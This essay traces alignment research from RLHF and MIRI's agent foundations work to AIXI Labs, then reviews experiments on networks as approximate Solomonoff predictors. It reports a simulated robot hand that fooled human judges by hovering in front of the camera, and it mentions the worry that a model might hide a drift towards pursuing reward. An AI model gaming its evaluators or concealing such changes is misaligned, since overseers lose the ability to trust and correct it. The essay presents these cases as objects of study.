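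Training with human feedback became one of the standard ways of training language models. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. The method uses no universal prior and no theory of embedded agents. It builds on earlier academic work on learning from preferences, and on inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed around 2000 to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, also has separate origins. Olah's work on it grew out of attempts to visualize what image-recognition networks had learned.

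The method is still open to Dai's objection that an agent can exploit a weaker evaluator. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the human judges to be holding the object.

The two traditions have more people in common than mathematics. Legg had argued about AIXItl on the AGI list and wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter before he co-founded DeepMind. Leike proved with Hutter that a bad universal prior can make AIXI perform very poorly, and later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. In 2024 MIRI reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team and that Christiano had become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. These careers make it plausible that capable people chose to work on alignment because of the early debates and learned from them which failures to look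 for, but they are weak evidence that the theorems influenced alignment techniques.

A sociological account supports the first half of that judgement. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that AI safety is a community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. They examine its web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions, and trace its founding ideas to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. On this view, a forum such as LessWrong matters because it recruits people and teaches them what counts as a good argument, which also makes it harder for members to notice their shared assumptions. Open Philanthropy's review fits that description fairly well, since members of the community funded the work and largely judged it, although they judged it harshly.

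The forums also had drawbacks. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem or afraid of being associated with it.

### MIRI gives up the research

From 2017 to 2020 MIRI's main effort was a new programme that required much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had largely failed. The agent foundations team continued at the same size, but MIRI (2024) says its general retreat from alignment research began in late 2020 and 2021. By January 2024 its priorities were policy and public communication. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, though it thought even this was very unlikely to succeed.

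At the end of June 2024 MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team, which included Garrabrant and Demski. MIRI praised the team's work in its newsletter but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

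MIRI's reason resembles the advisers' warning in 2016 that the work was unlikely to matter if deep learning succeeded quickly. It is a judgement about time and doesn't imply that the mathematics was wrong or that the problems weren't real. One reader of the newsletter asked why an organization that wanted to pause AI wouldn't pay for the research the pause was meant to allow. The reply was that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but its leaders didn't have enough hope in this kind. In a later discussion about why people should donate to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee gave a personal opinion that the team was "a slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

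The research continues on a small scale, and some of the former team work independently. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* invited 30 to 40 people to a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, with sessions on updateless decision theory and embedded agency. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* described plans for the third conference in the series, in March 2026, with about 35 people and logical induction among the topics.

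### A laboratory named after AIXI

In 2026 Cole Wyeth and others started AIXI Labs, whose funders include the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a British government programme. The laboratory aims to strengthen the technical case that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic, so that scientists agree on this sooner, and to build safer agents based on Michael Cohen's research on cautious versions of AIXI. Its staff plan to prove results about idealized agents first and then test them on agents built from language models.

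The laboratory's founders argue that standard theories of reinforcement learning leave out the main difficulty. Those theories usually assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, whereas a powerful AI might make one that nobody can reverse. AIXI's environments include traps of this kind. Wyeth holds that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the alignment problem, a view the announcement calls a "modest stance". The founders also believe that agents trained by reward over long periods will come to resemble some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, though they admit this claim needs to be made more rigorous.

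A commenter on the announcement objected to that belief, arguing that the systems companies build need not approach AIXI just because one can define a series of agents that does. AIXI's formula treats reward as the goal, whereas engineers use it as a signal to produce some behaviour and keep only the training methods for which the signal works. They have settled on training a model to predict text and then rewarding it on short tasks, with a reward that is fairly hard to tamper with. If longer tasks made models ignore what the signal was for, engineers would have a reason not to use them. This is a good objection to the idea that AI will drift towards AIXI automatically, but it is less reassuring if a model can hide such a change or if competition pushes companies towards longer tasks anyway.

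Someone else worried that a better understanding of AIXI would help people build dangerous systems. The reply was that the best known approximation of AIXI is already a language model, and that the laboratory was only trying to develop a theory of what these models do. Wyeth has become more convinced that superintelligence may arrive soon, partly because predictions based on his earlier view of the limits of language models had been poor.

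### Do these theories need experiments?

AIXI Labs intends to test its theories on real systems, but not everyone in agent foundations sees the need. In *Agent Foundations*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, Alex Altair wrote that it was hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to the work. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and Altair thought current models don't display the phenomenon being studied. Chemists need experiments because many different laws of matter are possible, but Altair argued that researchers already know the laws that apply to AI, which are those of computation and learning algorithms, and need to work out their consequences.

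The essay's model was computer science. In 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, Turing worked out what computers can and can't do. Altair thought Turing had been trying to build better computers, but readers pointed out that Turing was answering a question in pure mathematics. The correction helps Altair by showing that a theory can prove useful even if its author wasn't guided by any machine, but it also makes Turing's success look more like luck.

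A reply longer than the essay itself mainly complained that people remember the few pieces of elegant mathematics that described the world and forget the many that didn't. Computation may be unusual in having a simple, exact definition, the critic argued, and there is no guarantee that agency has one. The critic also thought theories of agency could be tested, since humans are intelligent and sometimes act like agents, and anyone can run cheap experiments on language models. A theory that applied to neither would probably not apply to the first dangerous AI, which will be a particular system with its own quirks. Another reader compared the field to string theory, which physicists have found very hard to test.

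A defender responded by listing concepts that came from thought and mathematics, including relativity, information theory and Turing machines, and added that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic replied that scientists had kept those theories because they later survived tests. Both are right, since thought experiments have often supplied theories but have rarely been enough to show that those theories apply.

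Altair later narrowed the claim, explaining that "experiments" had meant something like training a neural network this week, and that no theory was yet definite enough to check. Altair still aimed to make predictions about current and near-future systems, after perhaps a few more years on top of the three already spent. This answers the charge of indifference to evidence but not MIRI's worry about time, and in the meantime an observer has no way to tell whether the work is on the right track.

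### Networks trained on random programs

In the discussion under Altair's essay, one researcher made a falsifiable prediction that language models would be reasonably good at predicting the output of random programs without any special training, and apparently they are. This is a loose test of the idea that networks learn to approximate Solomonoff induction when they are trained to predict. Others have tested that idea more carefully.

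In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, including Hutter, generated random programs, ran them on a simple universal machine, and trained neural networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. A network that does this well must in effect weigh the programs that could have produced the symbols so far. Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's predictions for comparison, so the team also trained networks on a much simpler family of random sources, in which each symbol depends only on a few recent ones. The exact Bayesian predictions for these sources can be calculated with the same data-compression method that let an approximate AIXI play Pac-Man.

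On sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training, the largest transformer did as well as the exact method, and larger networks generally did better than smaller ones. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed, and an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time did best. So the largest transformer had learned to imitate the ideal within the range of its training but hadn't learned a procedure that works at any length. Solomonoff's guarantee, in contrast, covers infinite sequences. Networks trained on random programs also did somewhat better on several other kinds of data, which suggests they had learned generally useful patterns.

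Peter Bloem extended this to real data in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025). He pre-trained a model on artificial data, which he made by repeatedly passing random noise through networks with random settings. The model could then make useful predictions about several real datasets without further training, and larger models did this better. When he trained it further on real data, it learned faster and generalized better than a model trained from scratch. This is roughly what one would expect if real data and the output of random computations share some structure, as a prior over programs assumes.

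Ordinary language models show something similar. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, again including Hutter, used DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had trained mostly on text, to compress other kinds of files. It reduced image patches to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, and speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. But these figures exclude the model's 70 billion parameters, which take up far more space than the files and would count as part of the program under Kolmogorov complexity.

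These experiments make it reasonable to treat Solomonoff induction as a rough guide to what large predictors learn. They don't show that a network weighs hypotheses by program length, since many other priors that favour regular patterns would give similar results on the same tests. The random programs were also short and ran for a limited time, so the experiments reveal little about Christiano's programs with inhabitants, which would need vastly more computation. All three studies concern prediction, but AIXI Labs also depends on the claim that systems trained by reward come to choose actions as AIXI does. The studies don't establish this, because a network can be an excellent predictor without pursuing any reward.
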